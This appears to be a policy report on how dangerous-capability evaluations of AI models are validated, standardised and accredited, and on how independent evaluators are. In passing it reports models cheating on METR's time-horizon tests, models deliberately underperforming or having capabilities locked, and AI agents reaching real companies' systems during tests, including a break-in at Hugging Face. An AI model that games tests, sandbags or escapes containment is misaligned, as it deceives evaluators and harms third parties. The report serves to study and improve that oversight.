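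Experts don't always agree on scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight aspects, using the same instructions. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum. On one aspect, alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203.

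The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong verdict would do the most damage. On some aspects, their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, enough for a model to pass with one psychiatrist and fail with another. Interviews suggested that they held different views of good care. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Averaging their scores would hide that disagreement without resolving it. Three psychiatrists are a small sample, but Caban sensibly concludes from the study that when graders can't reach the minimum agreement required, the evaluator should define the question better instead of lowering the minimum.

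Narrower questions can help graders agree. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, reports agreement of 0.77 between clinicians after its developers narrowed the questions and arranged them as a sequence of decisions. AI graders agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. Agreement at that level would meet a minimum of 0.70 but not 0.80. AI graders did worse on safety in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), where their consistency was 0.48, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.86.

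Agreement can also vary greatly within one study. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged how models responded to a user whose delusions grew worse over time. Alpha was 0.761 for how far the model had recognised the problem, but only 0.350 for the emotional support it gave. A regulator would therefore have to set a minimum level of agreement for each judgement separately, since a good average could hide a poor result on the one that matters. If a judgement fell below the minimum, Eide and Holt would leave it out of the certificate and require operational controls, such as human supervision, instead.

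### Testing the test before any model runs

Evaluators can find many faults before they test a model. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes checks for tasks in which information changes while an AI agent is working. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment and the location changes after the agent has seen it. The researchers first confirm that the change happens once, at the right moment, and affects nothing else. They then run a script that completes the task correctly, to prove it is possible, and scripts with a deliberate weakness, which should fail. Finally, they give the scoring program both sound and corrupted records to see whether it can tell them apart. If a check can't run, the task doesn't count as having passed it.

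Running a script that does nothing would have exposed the fault in the airline tasks. Finding the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified would take several correct solutions that differ in their details, because the original programmers' solution passes those tests.

Kadu and colleagues also tested how well their system detects corrupted records after a run. It accepted none of the 26 corrupted records that other testers had created using only the written rules. It caught 25 of 39 in a second set from an external generator, while simple checks of the logs caught four. The second result is more useful to a regulator because that set includes faults the system's designers hadn't anticipated. Kadu and colleagues acknowledge that passing their checks doesn't rule out unknown kinds of fault.

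Their system also decides whether a run was valid before it decides whether the agent succeeded. If the software never showed the agent the information it was supposed to receive, the run doesn't count as the agent's failure. Such a rule would have helped in the international hacking exercise, where faults in the test environment may have lowered the models' scores.

### A reliable score for the wrong thing

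A test can pass all these checks and still measure something other than the danger it was meant to detect. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its designers claim. Caban gives the example of a program that grades answers to a question about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris". It would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so no agreement statistic would reveal the mistake.

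Caban suggests multiplying three scores, for the tasks, the simulated users and the grading, to set a limit on the validity of the whole evaluation. Scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 would give a limit of 0.42. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and couldn't calculate it for any of the five test configurations examined. The three scores measure different things, so their product isn't the probability that a verdict is right, and a regulator couldn't use it in place of sensitivity and specificity.

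Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of validity instead. One is whether the test covers the capabilities it is meant to measure. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public tests that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Evaluators examine some of these capabilities in other ways, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model's average on the public tests is almost no evidence about them. Another is whether the test separates the capability from general ability. If models' virology scores always rose in step with their scores in school mathematics, the virology questions might add little information about biological risk.

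The most direct evidence would be that scores predict real outcomes. In biology, existing studies of novices have produced conflicting results. To test whether virology scores predict danger, researchers could choose five models with different scores and give each to a separate group of novices. A sixth group would have only the internet. Detecting a doubling of success would require 440 people per group, or 2,640 in total.

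## What do current standards require of an evaluation?

By autumn 2026, governments, researchers and AI companies had published seven main guides to evaluating AI models. Evaluators following them should use sound methods and disclose what they did. Any numbers in the guides concern procedure, and no guide sets a minimum sensitivity, specificity or detection limit.

### Sound methods without a pass mark

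The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the closest connection to binding law. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. An appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The government institutes behind the joint testing exercises completed that document in July 2026.

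Internal validity means that a score reflects the model's ability rather than a fault in the test. External validity means that the result would also hold in real use. An evaluation is reproducible if another team can follow the same method and get about the same result. All three are matters of degree, so a regulator would need a numerical threshold to decide that an evaluation had failed. For example, Singapore's first score for Llama-3.1 on school mathematics was 6.5 points below the American score, and the definition of reproducibility doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable.

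The Code also expects developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation and, with some exceptions, to bring in qualified outside evaluators. A state-of-the-art requirement compares an evaluator's methods with those of other evaluators, not its findings with what the model can actually do. An evaluator could therefore use the best method available and still fail to detect that a model is capable, as the results of Niyigaba and colleagues on locked models suggest.

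American guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released the first draft of its guide AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guide covers the use of benchmarks, from choosing one to reporting the result. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that software scores automatically. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. The comment period ended on 31 March, and the Network's July guidance still cites the first draft.

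A companion report, AI 800-3, covers how to calculate the uncertainty. NIST analysed the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks with a statistical method that can separate differences between models from differences in question difficulty. In many cases the method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. But an uncertainty interval of this kind covers only chance variation, not differences in prompting like those between the American and British reading tests of Llama-3.1.

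In another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST leaves the standard to the user. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation starts from its own objectives and works through four stages to build an assessment that suits them. A developer could use this method to set a performance floor for its own evaluations, but it would choose the number itself and could pick one that its tests already meet. In its outline for a future formal standard on AI testing, NIST also leaves organisations to define the requirements.

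NIST has since moved on to uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person can do. It published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November and will take comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term American officials now often use for advanced AI.

### Numbers for the procedure

The Network gives specific numbers for one step, in which evaluators try different prompts and settings to bring out a model's best performance. It advises them to study two to five questions closely, use 70–80% of the questions to choose the prompts and settings, and keep the other 20–30% for the final score. The groups must not overlap, or luck will inflate the final score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt would score 50% in the long run. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will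 score about 59% by chance.

The split prevents that error but makes the final score less precise. OpenAI's virology set has 322 questions, so the final score would depend on only 64 to 97 of them. For a model close to the 31% threshold, the margin of error would grow from about 5 points to 9 to 11 points. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. It also recommends a power analysis, where possible, to decide how many questions a test needs, but doesn't specify how much power is enough.

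The Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, which would include setting a performance floor. It also excludes some of the most informative tests for danger: studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of AI agents, such as attacks on simulated networks. UK AISI reports that the members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks outside evaluators to treat Codex, its software for running coding agents, as a "common floor" for testing what its models can do. Evaluators may use other harnesses, but they should run at least a baseline through the interface customers are likely to use.

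This rule addresses a cause of missed capabilities that extra attempts can't fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated network attacks when the harness condensed earlier material, which preserved what the task required. The company calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and asks evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if performance was still rising when the budget ran out. It cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the end.

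It is easy to check whether an evaluator ran the Codex baseline, as it is with AEF-1's 20 business days. But OpenAI doesn't specify how many capable models a test with Codex must catch. The rule also applies only to OpenAI's models and makes outside evaluators depend partly on OpenAI's software. An examiner could measure how much the rule helps by hiding skills in several OpenAI models and counting how many of the models an evaluation flags with and without Codex.

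### What a report should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed disclosure rules. It is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with their models, and was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers question sets on chemistry and biology. A report should give the number of questions, an example with the model's response, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the elicitation methods. It should also give the number of runs, the uncertainty of the score and, if people marked the answers, how closely they agreed.

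One item in the STREAM checklist has developers state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. This item is the most useful for setting a minimum standard because it gives others a claim to test. An examiner could put the same questions to reference models and count how often the developer's rule is correct. Without that step, readers can't tell how often the rule is wrong. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. Readers can also use the checklist to score a report, though the graded example in the paper is invented.

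Canada's AI safety institute wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluation reports. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The institute also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

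OpenAI asks evaluators to report how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken questions and deliberate underperformance, and how any confirmed cases changed the score, neither of which an interval shows. For instance, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating.

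Some details could help an attacker, so none of these issuers asks for everything to be public. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body in the report.

### Test questions that nobody has seen

If a model was trained on the test questions, it can score well by recalling the answers. This fault, known as contamination, was one of the problems with SWE-bench Verified.

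NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) addresses contamination by keeping the test data away from developers. Under a road map published in July (NIST, 2026), a data provider submits an original dataset, which nobody else can access, and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in its own closed environment. It then publishes each model's score with a measure of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds. NIST has warned against reading too much into early results because there are so few tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

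In a test for a dangerous capability, contamination would mostly cause false alarms, because a model could reach the threshold by recalling memorized answers without having the skill. Keeping the questions secret therefore mainly protects specificity. It does little for sensitivity, since a model given weak prompts or a poor harness will score too low on secret questions too. Secrecy can also make mistakes in the questions harder to find, because fewer people read them.

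As a compromise, the Canadian institute suggests that evaluators publish part of a question set and hold back the rest. If a model does much better on the published part, it has probably seen those questions. But ISED cautions that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators would have to hold back a large share.

The American government is also using secret questions in a field closer to catastrophic risk. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale AI developed it with NIST's AI centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. To find the test's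 own error rates, Scale would also have to know which of these models could really help a novice cause harm.

AITE's design could also help with that problem. A neutral host such as NIST could hold secret reference models instead of secret questions, and evaluators would volunteer to test them. The host would then publish how many of the capable models each evaluator flagged and how many of the others it cleared.

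### Reviewing another team's test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, has described how its members use outside assessors. Some assessors repeat the developer's tests, especially when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. Others review the test design, looking for tests that are too easy to give a useful warning or too hard to reveal a danger within an attacker's reach. Assessors may also examine the reasoning that leads from the results to the release decision. The Forum tells them to check, among other things, whether a failure to find a danger has been treated as evidence that none exists.

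These are the right questions about false alarms and missed capabilities, but the Forum doesn't say how many of either would be acceptable. It presents its account as current practice "rather than prescribed standards, especially as they do not exist at this time".

The table compares the seven guides. The last column gives the closest thing to a minimum standard in each. No guide sets a numerical minimum for accuracy.

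| Guide | Status | What it asks about error | Other numbers | Closest thing to a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, but linked to binding duties | Valid and reproducible results | None for error | "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility" |
| NIST, AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Confidence intervals or standard errors | None for error | "preliminary best practices" |
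| NIST, TEVV-Athlon | Voluntary draft | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | "customized assessments of AI systems based on organizational TEVV objectives" |
| The Network | Voluntary | Uncertainty, and power analysis where possible | 20–30% of questions for the final score | "Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set during tuning" |
| McCaslin and colleagues, STREAM | Voluntary | Uncertainty, number of runs, agreement between graders | None for error | "what evaluation results would 'rule in' or 'rule out' capabilities of concern" |
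| OpenAI | A request to its outside evaluators | Checks for cheating, refusals and other distortions | None for error | "at least run a baseline through the same agentic interface" |
| Frontier Model Forum | A description of members' practice | Review of tests that over- or underestimate risk | None for error | "independence of judgment, technical rigor, clear methodology" |

Laws on who may act as an auditor or evaluator do not address the accuracy of the test itself.

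### What disclosure achieves without a floor

Disclosure lets readers judge an evaluation for themselves. For example, anyone can calculate an upper limit on the success rates of the models that failed "The Last Ones", because AISI published the number of attempts. A full record also helps other teams explain conflicting scores and retest a model later.

But a poor evaluation can satisfy a disclosure rule. An evaluator could report that the model failed all five attempts, list the model version, prompts and token budget, and add that the true success rate might be as high as 45%. The report would be complete and honest, and the developer could still cite it as grounds for release. If the rule also required at least 59 attempts, five would be too few to clear the model.

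Without a minimum standard, someone has to read the report, recognise the evaluation's weakness and have the power to object before the release. There may not be time for this. McCaslin and colleagues note that teams often run and review these evaluations under intense time pressure, so STREAM's reporting criteria include how long developers allowed for interpreting the results before deployment.

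An evaluator also can't disclose a test's sensitivity if nobody has measured it. A small addition to the existing rules would at least make the missing measurement visible. Each report could state how many reference models the test has been tried on and how many of the capable ones it flagged, even if both numbers are zero.

### Why the issuers set no minimum

NIST's main reason is that the field is young. It writes that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge", and it asked commenters which of its recommendations were established and which were still emerging. McCaslin and colleagues also expect to revise STREAM as the science develops. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and that few people understand both AI testing and a field such as biology. The Forum lists accreditation and standard methods as future work.

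A high minimum standard could also exclude small evaluators because of its cost. The Network has not settled whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing power counts as good practice, or which steps small evaluators should prioritize. OpenAI says that building a special harness for each task and system would be ideal for elicitation but is currently impractical. Costs would vary by evaluation, since repeated attempts at a network attack would cost far less than a laboratory trial with hundreds of novices.

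NIST justifies TEVV-Athlon's flexibility by pointing to the many ways people use AI. This is convincing for AI in general, since a hospital's scheduling software and a chatbot need different tests, but less so for a short list of catastrophic capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues started with chemistry and biology partly because experts seem to agree more about capability thresholds there than in many other fields.

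The Canadian institute objects that overly rigid reporting rules "risk encouraging gaming or limiting innovation". Gaming would also be a problem for a performance floor unless the reference models were secret. Developers have an interest in flexible guidance because their own tests would have to meet any floor, but public bodies without that interest also support it.

The shortage of reference models is a stronger reason than any of these, because an issuer that required a sensitivity of at least 90% could not have checked whether any evaluation met that requirement.

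## Who certifies evaluators, and on what grounds?

An examiner without reference models can't measure how often an evaluator misses a capability, but can still check the evaluator's staff, procedures and finances. The accreditation schemes and laws announced by November 2026 rely mainly on these checks. The checks may keep out incompetent or dishonest firms, but they don't help a developer or regulator choose between two well-run firms when only one would find a dangerous capability.

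### Accreditation for commercial testers

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) is for firms that test applications built on generative AI, such as a bank's chatbot. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, is responsible for it. Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that a minister announced the scheme on 18 May and that its launch is planned by the third quarter.

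AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes a two-part assessment. In the technical part, the foundation checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the government's starter kit for testing applications based on language models. In the company part, the firm must show a relevant track record, sustainable finances, enough capacity and a commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must show again that it is competent.

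These checks should help a bank avoid a tester that can't finish the job. However, the published criteria don't include a minimum detection rate, and the foundation warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe. Accreditation covers only the types of risk that the firm has shown it can test for.

CREST, a non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, opened a similar scheme in August 2026. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, staff, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. The firm must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing or apply for it at the same time. In penetration testing, a client pays testers to attack its systems and find weaknesses. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, firms that aren't CREST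 members can apply too.

CREST's chief executive told Tarre that offering to test AI systems and showing the ability to do it well are "two different things". Reviewing the evidence behind a firm's conclusions helps to distinguish them, because it can expose a reported flaw that isn't real. It is much less useful for missed flaws, since a tester who overlooks a flaw records nothing about it. CREST could test for missed flaws by giving each applicant a system with hidden flaws. That would be easier than hiding a dangerous skill in a model, because security examiners can build a weakness into ordinary software and confirm that it works.

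### What the international standards check

Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) could apply to AI evaluation. ISO/IEC 17025 sets general requirements for laboratories that test anything from drinking water to steel. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose, to estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where possible, to compare its results with those of other laboratories, for example through proficiency testing.

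The proficiency testing requirement in ISO/IEC 17025 comes closest to checking whether an evaluator detects what is present, because a proficiency test compares the laboratory's answer with a known one. But the requirement applies only when a suitable test is available, and there is no established proficiency test for dangerous capabilities in AI models. An AI evaluator could therefore meet the standard with good procedures and no measured detection rate. The standard also sets no pass mark, because the acceptable error for a drinking water test doesn't apply to a steel test.

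ISO/IEC 17043 requires organisations that run proficiency tests to design each round properly, justify the answer they treat as correct, check that the samples stay stable and prevent participants from colluding. An organisation that tested AI evaluators would need evidence that each reference model has or lacks the capability being tested, and would have to give every evaluator the same version of the model with the same settings.

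ISO/IEC 42006 deals less directly with testing, because it applies to organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to control its AI. BSI, the British standards body, published it in July 2025 and warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard*. Hundreds of firms in Britain were already selling AI assurance services. A certifier that meets the standard can confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing models before release without having to find out how many capable models the procedure would miss.

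### California's two laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a process to designate "independent verification organizations". The law gives the agency until January 2028 to decide what applicants must show and how they can lose their status. An executive order moved the deadline for the application requirements and criteria to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

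The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess risks and choose suitable metrics, whether it has enough technical experts, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. The law doesn't require applicants to show how often their proposed measures are wrong.

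Because the four criteria are only a minimum, the agency could add a blind test without a new law. It could probably also act on a bad result, because the grounds it must consider for suspending an organisation include misrepresentation, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that reasonably calls the organisation's competence into question.

The power to suspend matters less while designation is optional. SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a designated organisation, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. The law does give developers one incentive. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. A developer could benefit even if the standard didn't cover sensitivity.

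According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission on AI standards and safety and provided for audits that could include an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency will consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

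The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that measures only a model's capabilities might fall outside this definition. The executive order directs the agency to finish key work on the registry by December 2027.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires registered auditors to file the standards they apply and the basis for any claims they make about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of their methods. This is the closest either law comes to requiring auditors to measure error. If SecureBio claimed that its virology test catches 90% of capable models, it would have to explain how it knows. But an evaluator that makes no such claim has nothing to explain, so the rule could discourage evaluators from publishing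 error rates. The agency could prevent this by asking every auditor whether it has measured its error rates and publishing the answers.

Auditors must also assign people who together have the skills for the job, follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and describe the limitations of each audit in its report. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem. The agency doesn't have to test applicants before registering them, and its website must state that registration is not an endorsement.

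The law treats licensed accountants differently. They automatically satisfy the rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the main standards, which require accountants to be competent for the work they accept. But the institute didn't write them for work such as getting a language model to attack a network.

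### What California's experts recommended

The executive order also asked a group of experts whether state law should go further. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), one proposal was that outside organisations should verify developers' safety filings against standards those organisations consider adequate. Under this proposal, a weak evaluator could choose a weak standard.

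The four experts reported on 18 November 2026 and recommended giving that job to the state. They said California should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also want the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical expertise, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports.

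A mandatory licence that a firm can lose for lack of expertise would be much stronger than the current laws, but officials would have to decide how to recognise expertise. CalMatters' list of the recommendations includes state standards for safety, security and transparency that refer to national and international ones, but no definition of an adequate audit or minimum detection rate. Since the existing guides don't contain a detection rate either, California would have to set its own. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

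### Audits without qualified auditors

Other governments are increasing the demand for audits before anyone has agreed what qualifies an auditor. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, a year before California's registration requirement takes effect.

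In Congress, the Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law. It has supporters in both parties, including Democrat Ted Lieu, who called for a committee vote in September, CalMatters reports. The White House Accord that six companies signed the same month calls for an outside auditor but sets no qualifications, so a company could keep its promise by hiring either METR or a firm that has never tested an advanced model.

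### Running a test safely

An evaluator also has to avoid causing the harm it is testing for. CalMatters reported that in 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites while evaluators were testing the agents' hacking ability. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed cases in which misconfigured tests let models reach real companies.

Better elicitation raises this risk. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator may remove its refusals, give it tools and let it run for a long time. These steps also make a mistake in the test set-up more harmful. An evaluator with high sensitivity and poor containment could do more damage than one that finds nothing. A competent evaluator has to confirm that the test environment is closed, limit what the model can reach, watch the run and be able to stop it.

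CREST requires its penetration-testing accreditation, which is useful here because penetration testers are used to working within limits agreed with a client. SB 813 also lists cybersecurity lapses among the possible grounds for suspension. But the two California laws cover auditors who work on behalf of a third party, and developers do much of their testing themselves. A safety requirement would have to apply to developers' own teams as well.

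An examiner could assess containment before the evaluator receives any capable model. The evaluator would set up its test environment, and the examiner would run a harmless script designed to break out of it. A pass mark of 100% makes sense here, as it does for blood typing, because one failure can hurt people who never agreed to take part.

### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

Proficiency testing of medical laboratories suggests a way to measure how well evaluators detect dangerous capabilities. A neutral examiner would hold a secret set of reference models, some with a dangerous capability and some without. Evaluators would receive the models without knowing how many had the capability. They would use their ordinary staff, methods and budget, and submit a verdict on each model before seeing anyone else's. Each field would need its own test.

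A verdict of "cannot rule out" should count as a flag, since developers often respond to it with extra safeguards. An evaluator that gave this verdict for every model would then catch every capable model but raise too many false alarms to pass.

A certification test for evaluators works only if it has separate pass marks for missed capabilities and false alarms. If a round had five models and a single pass mark of 80%, an evaluator that flagged every model would pass whenever at least four of them had the capability being tested.

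A stricter round might contain ten capable models and ten harmless ones, and the evaluator would have to classify at least eight of each group correctly. An evaluator that failed two rounds out of three would lose its status, as under the rules for medical laboratories. The table shows how evaluators of different quality would do if their errors were independent.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of passing one round | Chance of failing at least two rounds in three |
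|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 98% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% | 56% |
| 70% | 90% | 36% | 71% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 99% |

The test separates good evaluators from bad ones well, but one in 20 evaluators with 90% sensitivity and specificity would lose their status by bad luck. An examiner could reduce that number by lowering the pass mark to seven, but more weak evaluators would then pass.

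The larger problem is the amount of work. At AEF-1's 20 business days per evaluation, 20 models would take one team 400 business days, or more than a year and a half. Computing could also be expensive. On a network attack like AISI's "The Last Ones", clearing the ten harmless models under a 5% limit would cost about $30,000 per model, or $300,000 for that one task.

Smaller rounds take less time but are much less informative. With three capable models and two harmless ones, an evaluator with 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a 43% chance of getting at least four of the five right, but only a 5% chance of passing the larger round. Even this small round would take 100 business days at the AEF-1 rate. An examiner could shorten it by allowing only two or three days per model, but the round would then measure how well evaluators work under time pressure.

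A cheaper option is for the examiner, with a developer's help, to send an evaluator a reference model that looks like any other version awaiting release. The evaluator would have no reason to try harder than usual or to search for a planted skill. The developer or the examiner would pay for the work, as with any other evaluation.

Each evaluator would receive few capable models, so the results would at first be a better measure of the field than of any one evaluator. Suppose ten evaluators received three different capable models each and flagged 24 of the 30. Their average sensitivity would be about 80%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 92%. An evaluator that flagged all three of its models could still have a sensitivity as low as 37%. Regulators could publish the average within a year but would need several years of results to judge individual evaluators.

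Accreditation based on such a test should expire, and AI TAP's 12 months is a reasonable starting point. An evaluator should also have to retake the test if it replaces its harness or loses key staff, because a small team's skill may depend on two or three people. If a later test finds that an accredited evaluator missed a dangerous capability, the examiner should investigate the cause, as the US Air Force does when an inspector misses a crack. A suspended evaluator could regain accreditation by passing two rounds of testing in a row, as medical laboratories must.

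The examiner would also have to keep the reference models secret and replace them regularly. It could use one set for every evaluator in the same round, which would spread the cost. However, there are too few suitable models to run the 20-model version in even one field.

### Too few evaluators

Buyers have trouble judging evaluators. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Brown would create accreditation before any other part of the system. According to Fathom, buyers now rely on reputation and personal contacts, and many existing credentials prove little. Fathom has an interest in this argument, because the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. But its account is consistent with the lack of measured error rates elsewhere in the field.

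Accreditation could also worsen the shortage of evaluators. AI TAP's requirements for a track record and sustainable finances would be hard for a new non-profit to meet, even without a fee. A cybersecurity start-up that wanted CREST's AI accreditation would also need its penetration-testing accreditation. California's agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The law funds the registry through fees on auditors, so the fees could be high if there are few auditors.

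Large accountancy firms would find paperwork and fees easier to handle. City AM reports that most of the "Big Four" are developing AI assurance services, and AB 1405 already accepts their professional standards. They know how to stay independent, document evidence and take responsibility for a written opinion. Fathom argues that most people with these skills do not know how AI systems fail. If regulators examine only procedures, they may approve firms that document well but are inexperienced in elicitation, and exclude small specialists with the opposite strengths.

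A blind test would be fairer to small specialists in one respect, because a team of five could pass it without a long track record. Their main obstacle is the cost of taking part. A government could pay for the computing and the evaluators' time. It could also accredit evaluators separately in each field, so that a biology specialist such as SecureBio would need to pass only in biology. New evaluators could be given provisional status and work alongside an accredited team until they had enough results of their own.

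If California required audits from licensed evaluators before enough evaluators had passed the licensing test, developers would have to wait or the state would have to lower the pass mark. The state could avoid this by first publishing each evaluator's test results without setting a pass mark. Buyers could use the results to choose an evaluator, and officials could see how many evaluators would meet a given standard.

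## Are evaluators independent enough, and do they see enough?

An evaluator could pass a blind test on reference models and still report too little about a real one. In a real evaluation, the developer decides what the evaluator may see, often reviews what it publishes, sometimes pays for the work, and chooses whether to invite it back. These pressures can lower an evaluation's sensitivity even when the testing is good. If a team detects 90% of dangerous models but words one in ten of those findings so mildly that nobody acts on it, it clearly flags only 81% of them in its published verdicts.

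### Pressure without a payment

In the summer of 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, examine its internal records. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, so under the original plan they would have drawn their conclusions from a less complete record.

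OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The two evaluators stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This pressure doesn't depend on money or a job, so a conflict-of-interest form wouldn't reveal it. Honest evaluators may feel it most, since they want to keep their access to AI companies for the public's benefit.

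The pressure doesn't suppress all bad news. METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol reported an unusual amount of cheating, even though OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, as METR disclosed at the top. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey, including its sample size.

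Readers can't tell how many other findings evaluators have softened, because they don't see the drafts. An evaluator could file its draft with a government institute before the developer comments on it. The institute could then compare the draft with the final report and publish how often the conclusions changed.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

Evaluators helped write AEF-1, a standard for judging their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025. The non-profit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) states that METR staff contributed to the standard.

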